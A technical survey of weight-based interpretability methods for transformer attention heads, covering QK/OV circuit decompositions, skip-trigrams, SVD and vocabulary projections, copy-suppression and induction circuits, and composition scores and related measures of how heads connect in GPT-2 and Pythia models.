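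$$8\,s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Kamoda and colleagues wanted to explain detokenization, the process by which early layers reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. The term with two token vectors shows which fragments attend to which. For the query token "iens", head 7 (counting from zero) scores " sap" highest of all 50,257 tokens, as in "sapiens", and "Al" second, as in "Aliens". For " Jackson", the head's top tokens are first names such as " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

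To find out which heads do this consistently, they compared the scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They measured agreement by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the scores rank frequent pairs above all others and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. Head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 11 averaged 0.81. Head 1 reached only 0.40, because its scores are highest when the two tokens are identical. The comparison uses word counts from a corpus but does not require running the model.

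The two purely positional terms favour nearby tokens. The term $b^\top p_j/\sigma_j$ rises almost steadily with position. Tokens cannot attend to later positions, so the most recent ones score highest. The term with two position vectors oscillates but also peaks close to the current token. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms puts nearly all the attention on the last few positions. On real text, head 7 showed much the same pattern at position 500. Head 1 did not match the positional prediction. Kamoda and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the head's much larger token term.

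They also removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing either of the two mixed terms changed the weights little, but removing $b^\top e_j/\sigma_j$, which makes a head favour certain tokens regardless of the query, changed them considerably. In head 7 this term correlates at −0.68 with token frequency, so the head tends to favour rare tokens.

The divisor $\sigma_j$ also raises the first position's score relative to other positions in GPT-2. The vector for the first position has exceptionally high variance, so dividing its negative raw positional score by $\sigma_j$ brings the score close to zero. An analyst who treated $\sigma$ as a constant would miss this effect. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that it lets heads attend to the first token by default when no other token is relevant.

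Their account of detokenization is incomplete, as they acknowledge. The six terms do not show how the model switches the mechanism off for words that are already single tokens and so do not need reassembling. The method also depends on GPT-2's position vectors and query biases, which many newer models lack.

### Skip-trigrams and their forced errors

In a one-layer model, the two expanded circuits together give rules of the form "if the current token is B and A appeared earlier, raise the logit of C". Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams and write them A … BC. To list skip-trigrams, they fix the earlier token A, then take the current tokens B with the largest QK entries and the next tokens C with the largest OV entries. One example is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which begins the word "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Choosing B this way compares QK scores across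 rows, so the order of the list is only a rough guide to what the head does.

A head cannot store each skip-trigram separately. Its attention depends on A and B, and what it writes depends on A alone, so its effect on C has the form

$$f(A, B, C) = f_1(A, B)\, f_2(A, C)$$

To support both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", a head has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV column for "keep" has to raise both "mind" and "bay". If the attention weight is 0.5 in both cases and both OV entries are 2, the head adds 1 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" after "in", and does the same after "at". It therefore also supports "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their models, but think the model still benefits on balance.

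This prediction about a model's mistakes comes from its weights alone. It applies to the head and not necessarily to the whole model, since another component can make "bay" less likely after "in". *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes how a model may encode skip-trigrams jointly across several heads when more of them share an earlier token than there are heads to separate them. Reading any one of those heads alone is then misleading. Elhage and colleagues add that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair because another head already handles that pair.

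### Singular vectors and vocabulary projections

Eigenvalues answer whether a head returns what it receives. For heads that turn one thing into another, singular value decomposition (SVD) is more suitable. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \mu_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $v_k$ are orthogonal to each other, and so are the $u_k$. For each $k$, the head projects the attended vector onto $v_k$, scales the result by the singular value $\mu_k$ and writes it along $u_k$. $W_E^\top v_k$ ranks tokens by how strongly they activate the piece, and $W_U u_k$ ranks tokens by how much the piece raises their logits. Flipping the signs of both vectors leaves their product unchanged, so attending to tokens at the bottom of the input list raises the logits of tokens at the bottom of the output list.

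For the QK circuit, the same decomposition turns the attention score into a sum, $\sum_k \mu_k (u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$, in which each term matches a direction on the query side with a direction on the key side. *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* shows how to avoid decomposing the full matrix. The analyst decomposes the thin query and key matrices, then combines their factors into a square matrix as wide as the head (64 × 64 in GPT-2 small) that has the same nonzero singular values as the full matrix.

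SVD shows that the 2 × 2 matrix in the counterexample to the copying score does not copy. Its singular values are 6.56 and 0.15, so the first singular component accounts for nearly all of the matrix. That component has input direction $(0.63, 0.78)$ and output direction $(0.98, -0.21)$, so attending to either token raises the output for the first token and lowers it for the second.

SVD forces singular vectors to be at right angles to each other, but the directions the model uses need not be. If two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can turn their vectors into very different mixtures of the original two, which also changes the token lists. The sharp drop after the 64th singular value of every GPT-2 head is due only to the head's width of 64 dimensions.

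In 2022, Millidge and Black had a language model describe the vocabulary projections of singular vectors. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, object that this approach leaves out which inputs lead to which outputs. Reading $u_k$ and $v_k$ as a pair partly answers this objection, but a single token usually drives many of the 64 pieces at once, and the head writes their sum.

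Dar and colleagues (2023) had instead looked for the largest entries in the expanded matrix. Elhelo and Geva object that tokens with long embedding vectors get large entries whatever the head does, and that the top entries may all come from a few tokens. They prefer to rank tokens by how much the head stretches them, $\|W_{OV}e\|/\|e\|$, and then look at the top outputs for each of the highest-ranked tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the two selections had an average overlap of only 0.01, measured as shared items divided by all items.

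### Searching every head for a known relation

Elhelo and Geva's main method, MAPS, tests heads for a relation the analyst chooses in advance. For "country to capital", they collected pairs of single-token words such as France (the source) and Paris (the target). A head's relation score is the share of pairs in which the target is among the $k$ highest entries of the source's column in the expanded OV circuit. They set $k$ to 10 for most relations and to 1 for copying, with larger values for Llama 3.1 because of its larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%.

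They applied this to 20 relations and six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For all models but the largest, they passed the embeddings through the first MLP layer before multiplying, because later heads read a stream that already includes that layer's output. This stretches the definition of static analysis slightly, since it runs one layer of the model on each vocabulary item, but it still needs no text.

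To check whether a 15% threshold was too lenient, they repeated the procedure with random matrices that had the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 passed, compared with 250 of the real heads.

The scores were checked against behaviour by running the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recording which tokens each head promoted at the last word. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between static and observed scores was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when the head was forced to attend only to that word. With normal attention, the correlation often stayed about the same, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for "word to last letter". For copying in Pythia 12B, it fell from 0.89 to 0.60. The prompts favour the method because the source word is always at the position where the head's output is measured.

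They then switched off the heads with the highest relation scores, up to 150 of them, and tested the model on questions that require the relation. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia 12B.

| Relation | All heads | Without the selected heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
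| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

The result for capitals is about as clear as such a test can give. But the heads selected for comparatives also matter for other tasks, so the label describes only part of what they do. This is common in GPT-2 XL, where 38% of the labeled heads had relations from more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation).

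MAPS also recovered heads that earlier researchers had identified by running GPT-2 small on sentences that require the right name, and it found 25 more heads that copy or suppress names. How often a head attends to a name cannot be inferred from its OV circuit, so these extra heads may work in other contexts or may rarely do anything.

Searching for a relation can identify successor heads, which the copying score misses. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn a number, month or weekday into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", in models of different sizes and architectures. They traced this to features, shared across the models, that represent numbers by their last digit. Elhelo and Geva report that Gould and colleagues also passed the embeddings through the first MLP layer before projecting onto the vocabulary.

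A head that mapped each of the seven weekdays perfectly to the next would have seven eigenvalues spaced evenly around a circle in the complex plane. These sum to zero, so its copying score would be 0, the same as for noise. The relation score does not have this problem. For "year to following year", the best head in Pythia 12B promoted the right year for every pair that Elhelo and Geva tested. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads also perform other tasks, so this name, too, describes only part of what the heads do.

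When the analyst has no relation in mind, Elhelo and Geva's second procedure takes the 30 tokens that a head stretches most, lists the top five outputs for each and has GPT-4o describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether a pattern was present.

### A head that suppresses copying

The most complete reading of a single GPT-2 head combines both circuits. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting both from zero. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which raises the probability of "war".

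The test of the OV circuit used the matrix $W_U W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$, where $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the most negative in each column. It was among the ten most negative for 84.70% of tokens and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. The pattern also held on real text. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

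The QK circuit needed a less obvious choice. By layer 10, the stream at the current position contains a prediction of the next token, and a prediction of "love" lies along the row for "love" in $W_U$. They therefore used the unembedding on the query side and the processed embedding on the key side:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of the vocabulary, which means that a query that predicts a token gives its highest score to an earlier occurrence of that token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues tested this by putting processed embeddings on both sides, and the diagonal became much less prominent.

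Next they measured how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains. They deleted everything the head does except lower the logits of attended tokens that the model was already predicting. They then compared the output with that of a model where they had replaced the head's direct effect with its average. The mechanism preserved 76.9% of the effect on OpenWebText. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends preserved 95.2%.

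These percentages only partly validate the QK reading. The test took the model's predicted tokens from each run, not from the weights. A stricter version, which kept only the part of each query along the unembedding vectors of predicted tokens, recovered less. So the weights show that the head responds to predictions in the expected way, but its queries also contain other information that affects its attention.

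Once an analyst knows which product to compute, screening other heads is easy. In GPT-2 Medium, two heads stood out most clearly in the same QK calculation, and both were among the three that lowered the correct name's score the most in a name-completion task.

### Why token readings weaken with depth

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a head reads the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding at each position. A head in layer 10 reads the sum of those two vectors, the outputs of 120 earlier heads and the outputs of 10 MLP layers. Ignoring biases, the query and the key are each computed from 132 components, which gives 17,424 pairs in the attention score. The token table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ covers one of these pairs. Nearly all the others depend on the outputs of earlier layers, which depend on the text.

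Only a few pairs of heads may matter on a given prompt. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) reports that, in a suitable basis, a small set of earlier heads is enough to explain a later GPT-2 head's output on the name-completion task. The weights alone are not enough to predict which heads a new text will involve.

On the output side, the problem mainly affects early heads. Later layers use most of what these heads write, so multiplying their output by $W_U$ misses most of its effect. Elhelo and Geva's automatic procedure found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% of heads in the early and last layers. Reading an OV circuit in tokens therefore works best in the later half of a model, provided that the attended position still carries the identity of its token. That condition seems to hold fairly often. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and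 relation, the procedure's scores predicted a head's behaviour about as well or better when the source was a name of several tokens than when it was a single token.

QK circuits in later layers lack this advantage. McDougall and colleagues found a substitute for $W_E$ because they already knew, from experiments on text, what their head responds to. The substitute fails for other heads in the same model, GPT-2 small. Some late heads start to copy a name when researchers disable the heads that normally copy it. For most of these late heads, removing the name's unembedding direction from the change in their queries made little difference, so the signal they respond to must lie in directions that this vocabulary projection does not show.

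### Attention between learned features

An alternative is to replace tokens with features that the model itself uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on recorded activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few learned directions. If feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and strength $a_f(i)$ at position $i$, the attention score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g$$

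with further terms for biases and for whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. The factor $d_f^\top W_{QK} d_g$ depends only on the weights of the model and the SAE. It plays the same role as an entry in the token table, but works at any depth where a good SAE exists. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* compiles tables of this kind for the heads of a Google model, leaving out the rotary encoding and the MLP layer between the attention heads and the SAE. Such a table can give a high score to two features that never occur in the same text.

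Kamath and colleagues therefore multiply by the strengths $a_f(i)$ and $a_g(j)$ measured on a prompt. In their "Aunt Sally" example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that attend to "Sally" combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts or uncles from these heads' keys, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally".

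In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the heads involved matched a "correct answer" feature at the right option. Part of the score came from the query-side bias term, so these heads tend to score correct answers higher even without a matching feature in the query. A table of token pairs would not have shown either finding. However, the method explains attention scores, not attention weights. A position can get a high weight because other positions scored low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that lowered those scores.

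Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without an SAE. The analyst chooses a property, such as the category of a word, and collects queries $q$ together with two kinds of keys. The keys $k^+$ match the query in that property, while the keys $k^-$ do not but are otherwise comparable. The difference between the average products,

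$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

is a matrix as wide as the head. Everything unrelated to the property cancels, and an SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that encode it in queries and in keys.

They first tested the method on single heads trained to find one item among 16 by matching two hidden properties. It recovered the number of dimensions each property occupied, as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head's width. Swapping the key coordinates of two items in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. They then used it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B to find subspaces for word categories and for features that bind related items together.

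Both approaches lose the main advantage of static analysis, which is that it needs only the weights. An SAE needs a large collection of activations before anyone can build a feature table, and contrastive covariances need queries and keys from inputs the analyst has constructed. Lee and colleagues' method also finds only the properties the analyst chooses to test. When the heads they trained were too narrow for both properties, the heads compressed them into shared dimensions, and the method no longer recovered the right number of dimensions. It is not known how often heads in real language models do this.

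## Measuring which attention heads feed which

The weights determine which directions an attention head can write along and which directions a later head reads, but not what the earlier head will write on a given text. The later head can use the earlier head's output if these directions coincide, but cannot do so directly if they are at right angles.

### Three kinds of composition

Take one earlier head with OV circuit $W_{OV}$. At position $i$ it adds $W_{OV} u_i$ to the stream, where $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the vectors it read. The stream is then $x_i = r_i + W_{OV} u_i$, where $r_i$ contains everything else. With primes for the later head, its attention score, leaving out the constant factor of 1/8, splits into four terms:

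$$x_i^\top W_{QK}' x_j = r_i^\top W_{QK}' r_j + r_i^\top \big(W_{QK}' W_{OV}\big) u_j + u_i^\top \big(W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}'\big) r_j + u_i^\top W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}' W_{OV}\, u_j$$

The first term does not involve the earlier head. In the second, the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys, which is K-composition. In the third it enters the queries, which is Q-composition. V-composition affects what the later head moves and not where it attends: the later head picks up the earlier head's output and passes it on through $W_{OV}' W_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues measure each kind by the size of the relevant product, relative to the sizes of its factors:

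$$C_Q = \frac{\|W_{QK}'^\top W_{OV}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}'\|_F \|W_{OV}\|_F} \qquad C_K = \frac{\|W_{QK}' W_{OV}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}'\|_F \|W_{OV}\|_F} \qquad C_V = \frac{\|W_{OV}' W_{OV}\|_F}{\|W_{OV}'\|_F \|W_{OV}\|_F}$$

The fourth term, in which the earlier head affects both queries and keys, needs no separate score because Wang proves that its normalized size never exceeds $C_K$ or $C_Q$.

The formula for $C_K$ contains the whole QK circuit, not just the key weights, because a head may have large key weights along a direction that no query ever matches. Such a direction has no effect on attention, and $W_{QK}'$ gives it a weight of zero.

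Under V-composition, the two heads behave like one additional head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. If each head attends to the previous token, the pair moves information by two tokens. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs virtual attention heads and found that they contributed little in the two-layer model they studied. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, so it could contain many more.

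The scores are easiest to interpret when each matrix has rank one. Suppose the earlier head only writes along a direction $w$ and the later head only reads along a direction $r$. The score then depends only on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $r$, and equals $|\cos\theta|$. At 60 degrees the score is 0.5, which means the component of the earlier head's output along $r$ is half as long as the output itself. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical $|\cos\theta|$ of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, so a score of 0.5 is about 14 times what chance would produce.

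### The induction circuit

K-composition explains how induction heads work. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has appeared once, and the text has now reached a second "D". To predict "urs", the model needs two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "D", and writes a transformed copy of "D" into the stream. The position of "urs" now also contains information about the token before it.
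2. At the second "D", the induction head forms a query from "D" and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. The key at the first "urs" contains the copy of "D", so the two match and the head attends to "urs".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "urs".

Without the previous-token head, the induction head could only match "D" with the earlier "D", and would copy "D" itself. The previous-token head shifts the keys by one position, so when the induction head matches a token, it attends to the one after it. Attention patterns alone would not reveal this, since they show only that the previous-token head attends to the token before the current one.

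The weights allow a check of both the matching and the copying. Matching depends on the K-composition term with tokens on both sides,

$$W_E^\top\, W_{QK}'\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

which should score a token highest against itself. Copying depends on the induction head's expanded OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}' W_E$. Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of both matrices for every head in the second layer. In a plot of how positive the two sets of eigenvalues were, all the induction heads were in the corner where both are strongly positive.

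This result is not circular, even though they picked out these heads partly for their large K-composition. The composition score is a norm, so it contains no information about sign. Multiplying every entry of the previous-token head's $W_{OV}$ by −1 would leave the score unchanged but flip the sign of every eigenvalue of the matching term, and the induction head would attend away from the tokens it now attends to. A large score therefore gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in the matching term, let alone in the second-layer OV circuits, which are not part of $C_K$. The error in their published diagram does not affect this argument, because the incorrect norm did not depend on sign either.

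Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where the statistics of ordinary text could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They say that models like GPT-2, which add position vectors to the residual stream, can implement induction with a second algorithm that uses those vectors. A head can therefore perform induction even if its K-composition score with previous-token heads is low.

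### Why raw scores mislead

Heads in real models read and write along up to 64 directions. For such heads, Wang shows that the square of the score is a weighted average:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the later head's $k$th reading direction and the earlier head's $\ell$th writing direction. The weights $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ are the squared singular values of the later and earlier heads' matrices, each divided by the sum for its own matrix. The score is therefore high only when both heads concentrate on a few directions and those directions coincide.

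Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally strongly, and the later head reads exactly the subspace that the earlier head writes to. These heads are as well connected as two heads of this kind can be, but only 64 of the 4,096 pairs of directions coincide, so $C^2 = 1/64$ and the score is 0.125. The rank-one pair at 60 degrees scored 0.5, so ranking pairs by raw score would misleadingly place it above this pair.

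A baseline helps. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Wang derives the chance level exactly by asking what happens if one head's directions are rotated at random while all singular values stay the same. The average of $C^2$ is then $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream, whatever the singular values are. For GPT-2 small, this is 1/768, whose square root is again 0.036. The variance does depend on the singular values:

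$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac1d\Big)$$

Subtracting an average corrects for the level but not for this spread. Two single directions score at least 0.04 by chance about 27% of the time, but for two heads that use 64 directions equally, a score of 0.04 is 11 standard deviations above chance. Measured in standard deviations above chance, the perfectly matched heads in the example score about 540 and the rank-one pair about 135, which restores the right order.

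### A census of head pairs

Wang calls the score a coupling coefficient and a model's full set of scores, including those for MLP neurons, its communication map. GPT-2 small has 9,504 head pairs with three scores each, giving 28,512 possible connections. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, between 70% and 89% of head pairs in each of the seven models he mapped scored more than two standard deviations from chance.

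The table gives the percentage of pairs that far above and below chance, for models before, during and after training.

| Model and training step | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia-160m, step 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160m, step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
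| Pythia-160m, step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160m, step 143,000 (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 46 / 9 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 143,000 (final) | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |

Almost all pairs in the untrained models are close to chance, which confirms the formula. During training, heads first come to share directions and later come to avoid each other's. Avoidance is most common in V-composition, which fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that V-composition was rare in their small models. Wang does not know why. The series for Pythia-2.8B has gaps because some public checkpoints contain the final weights under an earlier label. Wang noticed this when their results matched to the last digit.

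These percentages do not mean that most heads in GPT-2 small exchange information. The rotation baseline assumes that a head is equally likely to use any direction in the stream, but training makes some directions, such as those that carry token embeddings, much more useful than others. Two heads can therefore overlap because both use the same common information. The formula also omits rotary rotation, so the Q and K scores for Pythia strictly describe attention at distance zero.

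Wang therefore uses a second baseline to decide which pairs to draw as connections. He groups the scores by kind of composition and by the number of layers between the two heads, which gives 33 groups in GPT-2 small. He compares each score with the median and typical spread of its group, then keeps the pairs that stand out after a standard correction for testing thousands of pairs at once. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections, or 3.7%. The measure of spread has to ignore extreme values. With an ordinary standard deviation, the strongest connections would inflate the spread up to fivefold, and 61% of the selected connections would no longer stand out.

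The correction aims to keep false discoveries below 5%, but a "discovery" here is only a pair of heads with an unusually high score for its group. If most pairs in a group communicated, the method would treat their scores as normal and select only the extremes. A selected pair may also never exchange information on real text, so Wang describes the map as showing potential connections rather than actual communication.

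### Freezing the heads around an induction circuit

The selected connections form a network, and Wang used a standard clustering algorithm to divide it into groups of densely connected heads. In GPT-2 small this gave five groups. One has 30 heads and includes all five induction heads that Wang had identified by running the model. Each of these five had a higher K-composition score with head 11 in layer 4, a previous-token head, than with any other earlier head, as the account of the induction circuit predicts.

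To test whether this group does the copying, Wang ran GPT-2 small on 32 prompts, each with 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The average loss was 12.61 nats (units of log-probability) on the first half and 0.21 on the second, and the difference measures how well the model copies. He then froze heads by replacing each one's output with its average over the prompts. A frozen head adds the same vector to the stream whatever the text, so later layers still receive roughly their usual input.

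| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Share of copying removed | Random heads from the same layers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 heads in the group | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The other 25 heads | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Previous-token head 11 in layer 4 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The remaining 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% |

Wang chose this group for the test after finding the five known induction heads in it, so the 94.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Freezing those five alone removes 60.8%. The result for the other 25 heads is better evidence that weights can be used to locate parts of a circuit, since no behavioural test had labeled them as induction heads. Freezing the five induction heads along with 25 random ones would test the group's boundary more directly.

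The last two rows show why it is hard to confirm a circuit by testing one part at a time. Freezing the best-connected previous-token head removes almost none of the copying, and freezing the other 24 heads removes less than the most damaging of their random controls, which removed 36.1%. Freezing all 25 together removes nearly three quarters. The model evidently has several ways to supply the induction heads with the input they need, so one can replace another.

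The results for the other models were mixed:

| Model | Heads in the group | Five induction heads | Whole group | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
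| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 Medium is the clearest case because the whole group is essential, while the induction heads found by running the model hardly matter on their own. GPT-Neo provides no evidence either way, since freezing random heads is nearly as damaging. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 43% of all heads, so identifying it does little to narrow down where copying happens. Half of the heads in its layer-matched control also belonged to the group, which explains the 90.5%.

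Wang also looked for directions in the residual stream on which copying depends. He pooled the reading and writing matrices of all heads with the embedding and unembedding matrices, took the ten directions they share most strongly, and kept the two that carry the most position information relative to token information. Deleting these two directions removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models, compared with at most 3% for two random directions. The search uses only weights for the GPT-2 models, but for the rotary Pythia models it also needs the position matrix that Wang estimated from activations. Using position information made a difference in Pythia-160m, where deleting the two most widely shared directions regardless of position removed only 46% of copying, compared with 95.8% for the two chosen for position. Deleting the two directions chosen for position also raised the loss on ordinary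 text by more than 8 nats in every Pythia model, so it destroyed much more than copying in those models.

### Scores that ignore singular values

Composition scores give the most weight to directions with large singular values. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira consider this a flaw, and in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* they propose a measure that treats all of a head's directions alike. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head's $W_O$ writes to, and let $U'$ be the same for the subspace that the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ reads. The Projection Kernel is

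$$\mathrm{PK} = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces, found by pairing off their closest directions one after another. The kernel is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It needs a baseline as much as the composition score does. Random subspaces in GPT-2 small average $64^2/768 = 5.33$, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so two heads that share exactly five directions and are otherwise perpendicular would be below chance.

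The disagreement is about whether a singular value measures how much a direction matters. If a head barely amplifies what it reads along some direction, the overlap there has little effect, which favours keeping the singular values. But the Frobenius norm treats the head's input as equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations are concentrated in some directions. A direction with a small singular value may therefore carry a stronger signal than one with a large singular value. Checking whether this happens in a given head requires more than the weights. The kernel for queries also leaves out the later head's key weights, so it counts query directions that no key could match.

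In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree for most pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among the pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19, so anyone who looks only at the strongest connections will see a different circuit with each measure.

To test which measure is more useful, Yamagiwa and co-authors labeled 36 heads with known roles among the 144 in GPT-2 small, most of them from the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They ranked all head pairs by each measure and checked how early the labeled heads appeared. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would score about 0.25, the share of labeled heads, so the composition score was barely better than chance. The kernel also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct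 (0.251 against 0.190). For V-composition in GPT-2 small, two general-purpose similarity measures scored higher than both.

A measure can score well in this comparison by ranking labeled heads highly, even if those heads do not feed each other. Some connections established by experiments on the name task have low kernel values and are not among the top 30 for each kind of composition. The main experiments also used weights without folded normalization, and the paper reports that folding changes composition scores substantially. Wang's scores come from folded weights, so the low figure of 0.265 may not apply to them.

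The kernel led to one new finding, that head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. This pattern would make sense if the head passed on information at the same position, and running the model confirmed that the head attends mostly to the current token. Its contribution is unclear, since the residual stream already carries information forward at each position.

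In models with grouped-query attention, heads that share key and value weights have identical kernel values for K- and V-composition with any earlier head. Composition scores can still differ between these heads, because $W_{QK}'$ also contains each head's own query weights and $W_{OV}'$ contains its own output weights.

### Low-rank channels between heads

An important connection can leave both measures almost unchanged. If two heads use 64 directions equally, share one direction exactly, and are otherwise related only by chance, their composition score is 0.039, compared with a chance level of 0.036. This is still about 8 standard deviations above the rotation baseline, but the median above-chance pair in GPT-2 small is 16 standard deviations above it for K-composition and 18 for Q-composition, so the shared direction would go unnoticed.

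Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, look for such directions by splitting one of the heads with a singular value decomposition. Each of the 64 components of $W_{OV}$ writes in a single direction, and Merullo et al. score each component separately against the later head. In the example above, the shared direction alone scores 0.125, more than three times the chance level.

They tested this on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier experiments had shown that four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 stop a mover head, head 9 in layer 9, from attending to "John", so that it copies "Mary". But pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably have higher raw composition scores than random pairs.

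When the scores were split by component, one component of head 6 in layer 8, an inhibition head, scored 5 standard deviations above that head's average component in Q-composition with the mover head. Each of the other three inhibition heads also had one dominant component. V-composition between the inhibition heads and an earlier head that detects repeated tokens ran mainly through two components.

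Merullo and colleagues then zeroed one singular value of the weights at a time and measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the component with the highest composition score reduced this difference by 7% to 14% in most cases, though removing it from head 3 in layer 7 had little effect. The reductions are modest, but each edit removes one of a single head's 64 components and leaves the other inhibition heads intact.

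They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along the writing direction of its main component. Scaling this vector up or down determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name in the sentence, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a position in a list rather than the identity of a name. The composition scores located the channel, but finding out what it carried required running the model.

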